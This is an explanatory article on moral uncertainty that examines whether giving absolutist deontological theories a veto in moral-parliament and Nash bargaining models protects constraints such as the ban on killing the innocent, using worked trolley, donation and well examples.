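# Veto rights for deontological theories in moral bargaining: can they protect absolute constraints?

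## What are absolute constraints, and what is a moral parliament?

Moral bargaining is a method for deciding what to do when unsure which moral theory is true. The person deciding treats the theories as parties to a negotiation and gives each influence in proportion to how probable it seems. Philosophers at Oxford developed the idea from 2006 onwards, at first under the name "moral parliament". The method suits theories that weigh goods against one another, because such theories can give up a little on one point to gain on another. It works poorly for theories that prohibit some acts absolutely, and one proposed remedy is to give those theories a veto over any option they forbid.

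### Absolute constraints

An absolute constraint is a prohibition on a kind of act that no amount of good can justify breaking. Suppose a mob will kill several people unless an official punishes a man the official knows is innocent. If there is an absolute constraint against punishing the innocent, the official must not punish him, even if the mob would kill a thousand people. A constraint theory is a moral theory with at least one absolute constraint. Utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total welfare, has none, so a utilitarian official would punish the man if that left less harm overall.

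Not every constraint is absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a rule that forbids killing an innocent person unless the killing would save at least 1,000 others.

The mob example comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, and LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* summarises how he used it. If we treat respect for rights as a goal, the best act is the one that leads to the fewest violations, whoever commits them. Nozick called this view a "utilitarianism of rights". It favours punishing the innocent man, since one violation is fewer than several. Nozick instead treated a right as a side constraint, a limit on what each person may do, so the official must leave the man alone even though others will then commit more violations. Similarly, I may not kill one person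 even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains. Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. Someone sacrificed for the general good gets nothing in return, and there is no larger social being to benefit.

Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute, in a footnote about averting "catastrophic moral horror". A constraint's form is independent of its strength. A side constraint may yield at some threshold, and a goal such as reducing the number of murders may outrank every other goal and still permit one murder to prevent two. Absolutists accept side constraints in Nozick's sense and hold that they never yield.

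Philosophers often express that strength as lexical priority, a ranking in which a second consideration counts only when the first is tied. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only to order words that share the first. For constraints, one can score each act as a pair (x, y), where x is −1 if the act breaks a constraint and 0 if it does not, and y measures the good the act does. One act ranks above another if its x is higher, or if the two have the same x and its y is higher. An act scored (0, 5) therefore ranks above one scored (−1, 5,000,000).

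The best-known use of the idea is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Its First Priority Rule, which Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* reproduces, places the principles of justice in lexical order, so that a society may restrict basic liberties "only for the sake of liberty". Rawls's later lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981) gives these liberties "an absolute weight" against the public good. For instance, a government may not deny a group the vote to stop it from blocking policies needed for economic growth. But Rawls added that the priority holds only under reasonably favourable social conditions, and that no single liberty is absolute, because liberties conflict and a society may limit one to protect others. Lexical priority for liberty therefore allows trades among liberties, whereas Nozick's side constraints forbid violating one person's rights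 to better protect the rights of others.

### Deciding under moral uncertainty

Few people are certain that Nozick was right or that utilitarianism is true. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts, such as whether a drug will work. An agent's credence in a theory is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent assigns to its being true. Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over whether one may act on a merely probable moral opinion, but the modern debate grew mostly after Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Moral bargaining assumes that credences in moral theories affect what people ought to do, which some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny.

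The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory in which one has the most credence. It is easy to apply, but its recommendations depend on how finely one divides theories up, which should not matter. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% credence in egoism, the view that one should serve only one's own interests. Each variant gets 9%, less than egoism's 10%, so the rule requires this person to follow egoism. The rule also ignores stakes. A theory with 51% credence on which two acts differ only trivially overrides a theory with 49% credence on which one of them is an atrocity. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule with Olle Torpman in 2014, gave it up in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every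 theory in which the agent has any credence, than another series the agent could have chosen.

A second rule brings stakes in. Expected choiceworthiness is the credence-weighted average of how strongly each theory favours an option. With two theories it is

p₁ × u₁(a) + p₂ × u₂(a),

where p₁ and p₂ are the credences and u₁(a) and u₂(a) are the scores that option a gets on each theory. One picks the option with the highest average. This is the most widely defended of the proposals, and it needs a common scale on which to read the scores. Take someone who splits credence evenly between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent, and who could kill one person to save five. The average depends on whether a net loss of four lives, as the utilitarian sees it, is a bigger or a smaller matter than breaking the prohibition, as the absolutist sees it. Philosophers have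 no agreed way of finding out, and some doubt that the question has an answer.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can also lead to fanaticism, where a theory in which the agent has very little credence controls the decision. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone who thought this theory almost certainly false might still have to arrange their whole life around not killing insects, because so much would be at stake if it were true.

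### The moral parliament

The third answer is the moral parliament. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested it in 2006 and developed it with a colleague, Toby Ord. He first published it on New Year's Day 2009 in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), as a metaphor that seemed to get things "roughly right". Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism would live mostly selfishly but might give part of their income to research on risks to human survival, because the utilitarian delegates would concede nearly everything else to win the issue they cared about most.

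An ordinary majority vote would undermine this, because the delegates of a theory with 51% of the seats would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a trick, which Newberry and Ord later set out in detail as proportional chances voting. The delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Because even a small party's votes have some chance of success, a large party has a reason to offer concessions in return for them. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates never learn this. They therefore bargain as if the lottery were real, while the agent avoids the risk of acting on an option that hardly any delegate supports.

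Newberry and Ord test the parliament on a case called Kira's Dinner. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Only humans count in Human Welfare, pigs also count but clams hardly do in Vertebrate Welfare, and all animals count in Animal Welfare. These three are forms of utilitarianism, so each permits only the dish that does best by its own measure. The fourth view, No Pork, is a constraint theory on which eating pork is always wrong.

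| View | Kira's credence | Dishes the view allows |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | the pie only |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | the linguine only |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | the curry only |
| No Pork | 20% | the linguine or the curry |

My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie, because Human Welfare has the most credence. Choosing the dish most likely to be permissible would give the linguine, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think that expected choiceworthiness and a parliament of a hundred delegates would both probably favour the curry, although their example does not include enough numbers to prove either claim. The curry is the dish least likely to be permissible, at 30%, but it would win because no delegate objects to it strongly, whereas sixty object strongly to the pie and Animal Welfare's ten object strongly to the clams.

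Kira does not eat pork, and the prohibition holds. But No Pork had only twenty delegates. It won because forty others opposed the pie for their own reasons, and the forty who favored it stood to lose only a slightly better dinner. The prohibition could have lost if No Pork had found fewer allies or if the other delegates had wanted the pie more.

### The Nash bargaining model

Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a family of proposals, since its verdicts depend on the voting rule, who frames the motions, and how many decisions the delegates take up at once. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) made one of these proposals precise by having the delegates bargain without voting. They took the standard economic solution to bargaining problems, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, and adapted it to parties of unequal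 weight.

The model needs a set of options (lotteries between options count as options too), a credence pᵢ for each theory, a score uᵢ(a) for each option on each theory, and a disagreement point, which is what we take to happen if the theories reach no agreement. Write dᵢ for the score of the disagreement point on theory i. The Nash bargaining solution is the option a that makes this product as large as possible:

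(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

Each bracket contains one theory's gain over disagreement, and the exponent is the credence in that theory. Options that would leave any theory worse off than under disagreement are excluded. Because the gains are multiplied, an option that gives one theory no gain scores zero, however much the others gain, so the solution tends towards compromise.

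Splitting a theory into identical copies changes nothing, since x^0.2 × x^0.3 = x^0.5, so the objection about egoism and the ten utilitarianisms does not apply to this model. The model also needs no common scale, because doubling all of one theory's scores multiplies every option's product by the same factor and the same option wins. It does assume that every theory handles risk as expected utility theory does, by averaging scores over the possible outcomes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit they do not know how to extend the model to theories that lack this structure, and a strictly lexical ranking lacks it.

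In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point might be a strike. Moral theories do not really negotiate, so no fact settles what would happen if their talks failed, and whoever uses the model has to choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list these candidates:

- the random dictator point, at which a lottery picks one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and the agent does what that theory ranks highest;
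- the anti-utopia point, which gives every theory the score of its own worst outcome among the available options;
- a point fixed from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A donor has 0.7 credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and 0.3 in one that counts only animal welfare. The donor can fund drug research on animals, rabies vaccination of dogs (which also protects people), or an animal sanctuary, or do nothing.

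| | Human theory (0.7) | Animal theory (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug research | 10 | 0 |
| Vaccination | 8 | 6 |
| Sanctuary | 0 | 10 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 5 |

With the credences and scores held fixed, the solution still changes with the disagreement point. If that is the anti-utopia point, (0, 0), vaccination scores 8^0.7 × 6^0.3, or about 7.3. Research and the sanctuary each score zero, and no lottery scores higher than vaccination, so the donor chooses vaccination. The random dictator point is (7, 3), because the human theory would get its 10 with probability 0.7 and the animal theory its 10 with probability 0.3. Vaccination then gives the human theory only 1 point more than disagreement would, and the solution shifts in that theory's favour, to an 80% chance of vaccination and a 20% chance of drug research. If disagreement means doing nothing, the point is (0, 5). The animal theory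 then gets half its best score without a deal, so its bargaining position is stronger, and the solution becomes an 87.5% chance of vaccination and a 12.5% chance of the sanctuary.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have become more favourable to the model. Their 2019 preprint tentatively ranked it below a version of expected choiceworthiness that first rescales the theories so that their scores are equally spread out. One of their objections was that the model's verdicts can change when the agent treats two independent decisions as a single large one. In the published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, later built a different bargaining model around the intuition that donors should divide their money among causes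 in proportion to their credences.

### The veto

All these models put every option up for negotiation, so an absolute constraint survives only if the outcome of the bargain happens to respect it. A veto is a theory's power to remove an option regardless of how the other theories rank it. The veto proposal gives each constraint theory this power over any option that would break one of its absolute constraints, and the theories bargain only over the options that remain.

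## What happens to an absolute constraint if no theory has a veto?

Without a veto, a constraint theory affects a decision only through the agent's credence in it and its scores for the options. Whether its prohibitions hold depends on how the agent combines the theories and what number the agent gives a violation.

### Infinite and finite penalties

An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of its scores on each moral theory, weighted by the agent's credence in each, so every theory must score every option. Suppose an agent has credence p in a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent and 1 − p in utilitarianism, and could kill one person to save others, for a net gain of n lives. An absolutist might score the killing at minus infinity. Since p × (−∞) = −∞ for every p above zero, the average is also minus infinity, and the agent must not kill, however large n is. The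 verdict would be the same if p were one in a billion, so infinite penalties lead to fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence decides the choice. Large finite scores can have a similar effect. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes an imaginary rescue robot for which a deontological theory with very small credence determines which room it enters.

Infinite penalties also fail when two theories assign them to different options. If an agent has even a one-in-a-billion credence in a theory on which letting people die is infinitely bad, then killing and letting die both have an expected value of minus infinity. The rule cannot rank them, even if the agent is 99% sure that killing is absolutely wrong. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, compares such problems to Pascal's Wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.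 He thinks decision theory needs a general solution, because these problems also arise for people with no moral doubts.

If the penalty is finite and equal to the loss of K lives, killing has the higher average when (1 − p) × n > p × K, or n > pK / (1 − p). With p = 0.1 and K = 1,000,000, the constraint fails once the killing would save more than about 111,000 lives. A larger K raises this threshold but never removes it. The agent is in effect deciding with a moderate theory, whose constraint yields at a threshold, instead of the absolutist theory.

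Absolutism can take several forms that are hard to represent with ordinary numbers. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney lists theories with infinite values, theories that rank options lexically, and theories that merely sort options into permissible and impermissible. His example of the last kind is an extreme libertarianism on which morality consists entirely of side constraints. Some philosophers would insist on assigning numbers anyway. Tarsney replies that forcing numerical degrees onto a theory without them solves the problem only for someone who believes a numerical substitute for that theory.

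An agent whose moral uncertainty is only between absolutist theories does not need scores. In Tarsney's case study, David divides his credence between two such theories, which share the rule that a prohibition applies when the agent thinks it more likely than not that the act would break it. David can stop Thomas from killing ten innocent people only by killing Thomas. He does not know whether Thomas is to blame for the threat he poses, and the theories disagree about whether one may kill an innocent threat. David must hold back only if he has more than 0.5 credence that Thomas is innocent and that killing innocent threats is forbidden. If he is 70% sure that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 60% sure that killing innocent threats is forbidden, his credence that both are true is 42%, so he may kill Thomas.

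This works because both theories accept a rule that utilitarianism does not. For agents with a wider spread of credences, Tarsney tentatively proposes combining the theories in stages. The agent first averages the scores of theories that share a scale, treats the result as a single theory's verdict, and then picks the option most likely to be permissible. He illustrates this with Dorothy, who sees a truck with failed brakes heading for five people. She can save them only by blowing up the truck, which would kill its innocent driver, Eustice, and destroy the priceless art he is carrying.

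| Dorothy's theories | Credence | Kill Eustice | Spare Eustice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain count | 0.3 | −30 | −100 |
| Beauty counts as well | 0.3 | −230 | −100 |
| Deontology that allows killing innocent threats | 0.25 | permissible | impermissible |
| Deontology that forbids killing innocent threats | 0.15 | impermissible | permissible |

The theory that forbids killing Eustice makes no difference to the outcome, whether or not the truck carries art. The first two theories share a scale, and their credence-weighted scores are −78 for killing him and −60 for sparing him. Their combined credence of 0.6 therefore goes to sparing him, which brings the total for sparing him to 0.75, and he lives. This result depends on the art. If the truck were empty, killing him would score −20 on both theories, for his death alone. Both would then favour killing him, and the total for killing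 would be 0.85.

### Why an absolutist ranking does not fit the Nash model

Bargaining avoids the search for a common scale, but the Nash model works only for theories that obey expected utility theory, including its continuity axiom. Continuity requires that if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B. People seem to accept this even when C is terrible. For example, someone who crosses a busy road to pick up a small prize accepts a tiny chance of death for a modest gain.

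A lexical ranking violates the axiom. As before, each outcome is scored as a pair, with −1 in first place for a violation and the good done in second place. Let A be saving five people without breaking a constraint, (0, 5), let B be doing nothing, (0, 0), and let C be killing an innocent person to save a million, (−1, 1,000,000). If we average the pairs, a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has −(1 − p) in first place. That is below zero whenever p is less than 1, so B beats the lottery. At p = 1 the lottery is simply A, which beats B. No value of p makes the lottery exactly as good as B, so we cannot reproduce the ranking by giving each outcome a single ordinary number and averaging in the usual way.

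An absolutist need not treat risk like this, but the alternatives may not fit the Nash model either. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, cites Sergio Tenenbaum's view that deontological rules apply to intentional acts, and that adding risk changes which act a person is performing. That view need not satisfy expected utility theory. The Nash model has nothing to offer an agent with any credence in a theory that doesn't satisfy it, which Lloyd counts as a serious disadvantage of the model.

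A constraint theory can therefore only bargain in the model by using substitute scores. The simplest choice is 0 for violating the constraint and 1 for complying. A lottery that breaks the constraint with probability q then scores 1 − q, so the theory bargains over the probability of a violation. Reducing the chance of a killing from 100% to 90% raises the score by as much as reducing it from 10% to zero.

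### The trolley bargain

A case from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows what such a trade leads to. A runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers. You can stop it by pushing George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, in front of it, but he will die. In their version, you have 10% credence in a theory that prescribes pushing him and 90% in a theory that forbids it, and they think you should not push him. The constraint faces a harder test when the credences are reversed, with 90% in the theory that prescribes pushing.

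Score pushing as 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and leaving George alone as 0 on the first and 1 on the second. A lottery that pushes him with probability q scores q on the first theory and 1 − q on the second. Let the disagreement point give each theory its worst outcome, (0, 0). The Nash bargaining solution is then the value of q that maximises

q^0.9 × (1 − q)^0.1.

To find it, take the logarithm, 0.9 ln q + 0.1 ln(1 − q), and set its slope to zero:

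0.9 / q = 0.1 / (1 − q), so 0.9 − 0.9q = 0.1q, and q = 0.9.

| Probability of pushing George | Product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 |

Under the bargaining solution, you should therefore use a random device that gives a nine in ten chance of pushing George. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove more generally that when two theories rank two options in opposite ways, and the disagreement point is set at the worst outcomes, the solution is always a lottery in which the probability of each theory's preferred option equals the agent's credence in that theory. The constraint therefore holds completely only when the agent is certain of it. Even with the original credences, you would have a one in ten chance of pushing George.

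A harsher score for killing would not help him, because rescaling a theory's scores never changes the Nash solution. If a violation scored −1,000,000 and compliance 0, every product in the table would be about four times as large (1,000,000^0.1 ≈ 4), and the highest would still be at q = 0.9. The number of strangers on the track doesn't matter either, because it only rescales the first theory's scores. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard this as a virtue, since it prevents a theory with tiny credence from dominating a decision just because its stakes are enormous. It also means that an absolutist gains nothing by insisting that killing is incomparably worse than letting die. An infinite penalty would break the formula, because leaving George alone would give the first theory a gain of zero and the second an infinite gain, and zero times infinity is undefined.

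The outcome depends on the disagreement point. The random dictator point leads to the same lottery, because no other option is at least as good for both theories. If disagreement means doing nothing, however, George is safe. Any chance of pushing him would be worse than no deal on the constraint theory, so the model rules it out, which in this case amounts to giving that theory a veto. George can also be safe if disagreement would be disastrous on the other theory, but only because that theory would then have a weak bargaining position. Suppose disagreement is exactly as bad as pushing George on the constraint theory. By a condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive, leaving him alone is then the solution if, on the other theory, the loss from disagreeing instead of leaving him alone is more than nine times the loss from leaving him alone instead of pushing him.

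Settling George's fate by lottery is also odd. *Rational Bargaining* (2026), a paper in economic theory, points out that a rational decision maker randomises between outcomes only when indifferent between them, whereas the Nash solution can select a coin toss between two outcomes but neither outcome itself. The lottery isn't a compromise in any ordinary sense either, because George either dies or does not, and the result will be completely wrong according to one of the two theories.

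### The moral marketplace and property rights

Kaczmarek and colleagues call their model the moral marketplace. They imagine a representative for each theory, who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. The disagreement point is the outcome in which they reach no contract and each spends their own share. The model suits charitable giving because money is easy to divide, but it is harder to apply to a push, which can't be divided so easily. They consider dangling George's legs over the track, so that he survives and the trolley kills only one of the strangers. This would still violate his rights and use him as a mere means, so it does not even partly satisfy the constraint theory.

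For indivisible choices, they suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in their theory. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts, which sometimes benefit them all. In one example, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other, while leaving both open saves some of each. The agent divides credence equally between Peter Singer's utilitarianism, which counts all the animals alike, and Shelly Kagan's view, which here counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. A coin toss between the two shafts would be worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Leaving both open is worth 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to leave both open whoever wins the draw.

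George's case has no such middle option. One representative wants the probability of pushing him as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible, so they have nothing to trade. With the credences reversed, so that only 10% is against pushing him, the random draw leads the agent to push George nine times in ten, as in the Nash model. The authors report that one of them finds randomising plausible in this kind of case and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Newberry and Ord reject it because they think what a person may do should not depend on a random draw. A second version of the marketplace therefore has the agent perform whichever option is most likely to win. This spares George when 90% of the credence is against pushing him. When only 10% is against, the agent is certain to push him, whereas the draw would have spared him one time in ten. The authors leave open which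 version is better.

Harry Lloyd, one of the three, also developed a related model on his own, the property rights theory, which drops Nash's solution so that theories without ordinary numerical scores can take part. Lloyd excludes any outcome that some party finds worse than disagreement, and any outcome for which some alternative is better for one party and worse for none. For each remaining outcome, he calculates the fraction of remaining outcomes that each party finds no better. His solution, Position Maximin, selects the outcome whose lowest fraction for any party is highest. This method needs only rankings, so a lexical theory can bargain without an invented numerical score.

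But a ranking doesn't show which options break a constraint. Imagine a choice between killing nobody, killing one person and killing two, where each killing saves many others. A constraint theory ranks these options in that order, from best to worst, and utilitarianism ranks them in reverse. Suppose also that both theories rank disagreement last.

| | Constraint theory | Utilitarianism | Least satisfied party |
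|---|---|---|---|
| Kill nobody | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Kill one | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Kill two | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

If lotteries are excluded, Position Maximin selects the option with one killing. The first step down in the constraint theory's ranking is the difference between an innocent life and a murder, but the method treats it like any other step. When there are only two options, such as pushing George or not, Lloyd uses a lottery weighted by credence instead.

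### Bargaining over many issues at once

These results all concern a single decision. A defender of bargaining can reply that real agents make many decisions, and that a constraint theory could give up everything else in return for keeping its constraint. Utilitarian delegates who care mainly about where the agent's money goes might readily agree that the agent should never kill anyone.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have an example in which this works. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. The donation matters much more than the killing under utilitarianism, and much less under the common-sense theory.

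| | Utilitarian theory (0.5) | Common-sense theory (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the average score is zero on both theories. If she treats them as one decision, the solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. Jenny then kills nobody, because the common-sense theory has conceded the donation. Killing one and helping the homeless is excluded because another option scores higher on both theories. The disagreement point is (−10, −10), the worst score for each theory among the other three options. The solution scores 19 above this point on each theory, while each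 of the other two options leaves one theory with no gain.

The common-sense theory is not absolutist. It weighs the killing 19 times as heavily as the donation, and an absolutist theory would presumably concede even more. But the protection depends on credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt keep the credences equal, and it is easy to vary them. Let c be the credence in the common-sense theory and q the probability that Jenny kills, with the money going to extinction risk either way. The solution maximises

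(19 + q)^(1 − c) × (19 × (1 − q))^c.

The best value of q is zero when c is at least 0.05 and 1 − 20c when c is smaller. Jenny therefore kills with probability 20% when c is 0.04 and 80% when c is 0.01. How strongly the common-sense theory condemns killing does not affect these probabilities. If killing were a million times worse on that theory, the theory's gain would be 19,000,000 × (1 − q), and the extra factor would drop out as it did for George.

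The protection also weakens when the choice is repeated. Suppose credences are again equal and Jenny faces many choices between killing one and letting two die, but still has only one donation to make. The common-sense theory can concede the donation only once, while the utilitarian theory has more to gain with each additional killing. The bargain permits no killing with up to 19 such choices, about a quarter of the killings with 38, and about two fifths with 100.

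The trade also requires the two theories to give priority to different choices. Suppose that killing one person would save a whole city, so that the utilitarian theory also gives the killing 19 times as much weight as the donation. Control over the donation is then worth little to either side, and the bargain returns to roughly an even chance of killing. Trading therefore protects a constraint when breaking it would do little good, but not when breaking it would do a great deal of good, which is the kind of case absolutists and their critics mainly disagree about.

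Jenny's verdict also depends on whether she treats her choices as one decision or two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Only a decision covering the agent's whole life would avoid an arbitrary boundary, and nobody can work with a decision that large. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a boundary they consider principled, which is that an agent's options are the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should consider them together, and the result of the bargain is that she spares the one person. The proposal may protect George less, since someone with seconds to act beside a trolley track may be able to decide only whether to push him.

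Lloyd's property rights theory deals with this by letting the representatives make contracts about future choices. In his example, the representatives of two theories with equal credence each control half of the budget in each of two successive periods, and each cares mainly about a different period. If each spends its own half as it likes, both score 750. If they swap, so that each controls the whole budget in the period it cares about, both score 1,100. The agent need not have planned this in advance. Lloyd's model reconstructs all the choices the agent has faced so far, as if the agent had always had today's credences and evidence, and works out which contracts the representatives would have made. He accepts that this is hard to apply and leaves finding a usable approximation to later work.

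Under such a scheme, the constraint theory's representative could buy the right to decide whether to push George, at a price that depends on how many people are on the track. Pushing him saves a net one life, and in another example from the Kaczmarek paper, giving a few thousand dollars to a malaria charity saves a child. The right would therefore cost a few thousand dollars, which a tenth of an ordinary lifetime's income would easily cover. If a million people were on the track, it would cost billions, more than the representative could afford.

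## How can a veto be built into the bargaining model?

An agent can give constraint theories a veto by removing the forbidden options before the bargaining starts, by choosing a disagreement point at which nobody breaks a constraint, or, in a parliament, by adopting a voting rule that lets one theory's delegates block a motion. The choice affects which theories get a veto and whether they can trade it away.

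### Removing forbidden options first

In the simplest construction, the agent first removes every option that would violate an absolute constraint of a theory with a veto. The theories then bargain over the remaining options, and lotteries between them, as they would without the veto. In the trolley case only one option remains, so George is safe whatever the agent's credences are.

A veto often doesn't change the outcome. The Nash solution stays the same when other options are removed, as long as it is still available and the disagreement point has not moved. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. The veto therefore matters only when the unrestricted bargain would have given a forbidden option some chance of being chosen.

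However, a veto can move the disagreement point. Suppose that in the earlier donor example, the animal theory, which has 0.3 credence, absolutely forbids the drug research and has a veto. Without the veto, the anti-utopia point is (0, 0), and bargaining from there leads the donor to fund vaccination. The veto removes the animal theory's worst option, and the worst that remains is doing nothing, which the theory scores at 5. The anti-utopia point therefore moves to (0, 5), and the sanctuary gets a 12.5% chance, as it did when the disagreement point was doing nothing. So the veto strengthens the animal theory's position in the rest of the bargain as well as banning the research, even though the research would not have been chosen anyway.

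To deal with a similar problem, options that no theory would want, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the anti-utopia point after leaving out any option that an alternative beats on one theory without doing worse on another. That would not help here, because drug research was the human theory's favourite. An agent who wants the veto only to remove the research should fix the disagreement point first and strike out options afterwards. With the point fixed at (0, 0), the donor still funds vaccination. If it is instead fixed at the random dictator point, (7, 3), the veto changes the result, and the donor funds vaccination for certain rather than holding the earlier lottery, which gave drug research a 20% chance.

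### Moving the disagreement point

The second construction needs no new rule. In the Nash model, an agreement must be at least as good as disagreement for every theory, so each theory already has a veto over any agreement that is worse for it than disagreement. The disagreement point determines how much protection that veto gives.

Suppose we have only 10% credence in the theory that forbids pushing George in the trolley case. That theory's score for a lottery is the chance that he is spared, so if its score for disagreement is s, no agreement can give him more than a 1 − s chance of being pushed.

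| What disagreement means | Constraint theory's score for it | Highest chance of a push that an agreement can contain |
|---|---|---|
| The worst outcome for each theory | 0 | 100% |
| A random dictator | 0.1 | 90% |
| Doing nothing | 1 | 0% |

If disagreement means doing nothing, George is completely safe, whatever the constraint theory's credence. The limit applies before the credences enter the formula as exponents, so a theory with 1% credence would protect him equally well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this as one way a theory with very low credence could determine a decision. Whether a veto should require a minimum credence is a separate question.

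This construction also gives every other theory a veto. Suppose an agent with 1% credence in egoism is deciding whether to donate money. Egoism ranks keeping the money above donating it, so if doing nothing is the disagreement point, egoism can block every donation. It could not do so under the first construction, because there the agent removes only the options that a constraint theory forbids.

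A right to refuse agreements is also of little use if the other parties can do what they like without an agreement. In the moral marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues, representatives who reach no contract spend their own shares, so the representative of the donor's human theory could put its 70% of the money into drug research without anyone's consent. To stop this, the agent would have to restrict what representatives may buy with their own shares, which brings back the first construction.

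### When every product is zero

Doing nothing seems a natural disagreement point for a constraint theory, but using it can prevent the Nash formula from selecting an option. In a hypothetical case, an agent has 0.8 credence in utilitarianism and 0.2 in a theory that only sorts options into permissible and impermissible. The agent can do nothing (the disagreement point), repair a village well, or kill an innocent person to greatly benefit others.

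| | Utilitarian score (0.8) | Constraint theory's score (0.2) | Gains over doing nothing | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Repair the well | 10 | 1 | 10 and 0 | 10^0.8 × 0^0.2 = 0 |
| Kill | 100 | 0 | 100 and −1 | excluded |

The veto rules out the killing, as intended. But the constraint theory gains nothing from the repair, so the product of the two theories' gains is zero, the same as for doing nothing. Any lottery between the repair and doing nothing also scores zero. The formula therefore cannot rank the repair above doing nothing, although the repair is better on one theory and no worse on the other.

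The size of the constraint theory's credence does not matter, since 0^0.001 is also zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm of a gain falls without limit as the gain approaches zero, so a theory that gains nothing makes the average minus infinity. Infinite penalties caused the same problem for expected choiceworthiness.

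Nash designed his solution for cases in which all the parties can gain from an agreement. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case close to an exception, in which a man can either give his savings to a malaria charity or buy a car. His common-sense theory permits both, so its representative has nothing to gain from a contract with the representative of a more demanding theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that either use of the common-sense representative's share is appropriate, and they welcome this because it stops morality from demanding too much. The same stipulation would be hard to defend in the well case, because it would allow the agent to do nothing when the theory with 80% credence recommends repairing the well and the other theory permits it.

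Economists who study fair division have a better fix. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) considers cases in which, for example, two people value only the same single item. One of them must go without, so the product is zero however the goods are divided. The standard rule, which the paper takes from Caragiannis and colleagues, first maximises the number of people who get something they value, then maximises the product for those people alone. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) applies the rule where only some divisions are allowed, which resembles a bargain after a veto. If everyone can gain, the rule gives the same result as the ordinary Nash solution. In the case of the well, one theory gains if the agent repairs it and none gains if the agent does nothing, so the agent repairs it.

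Counting the parties that gain works when the parties are people, but a count of moral theories depends on how finely one divides them. My Favourite Theory has the same fault. It would be better to add up the credences in the theories that gain.

An even simpler fix works for a theory that only sorts options. The agent keeps the limit that the theory imposes but leaves the theory out of the product. Repairing the well then scores 10^0.8, or about 6.3, and doing nothing scores zero. This is the same as the first construction with doing nothing as the disagreement point.

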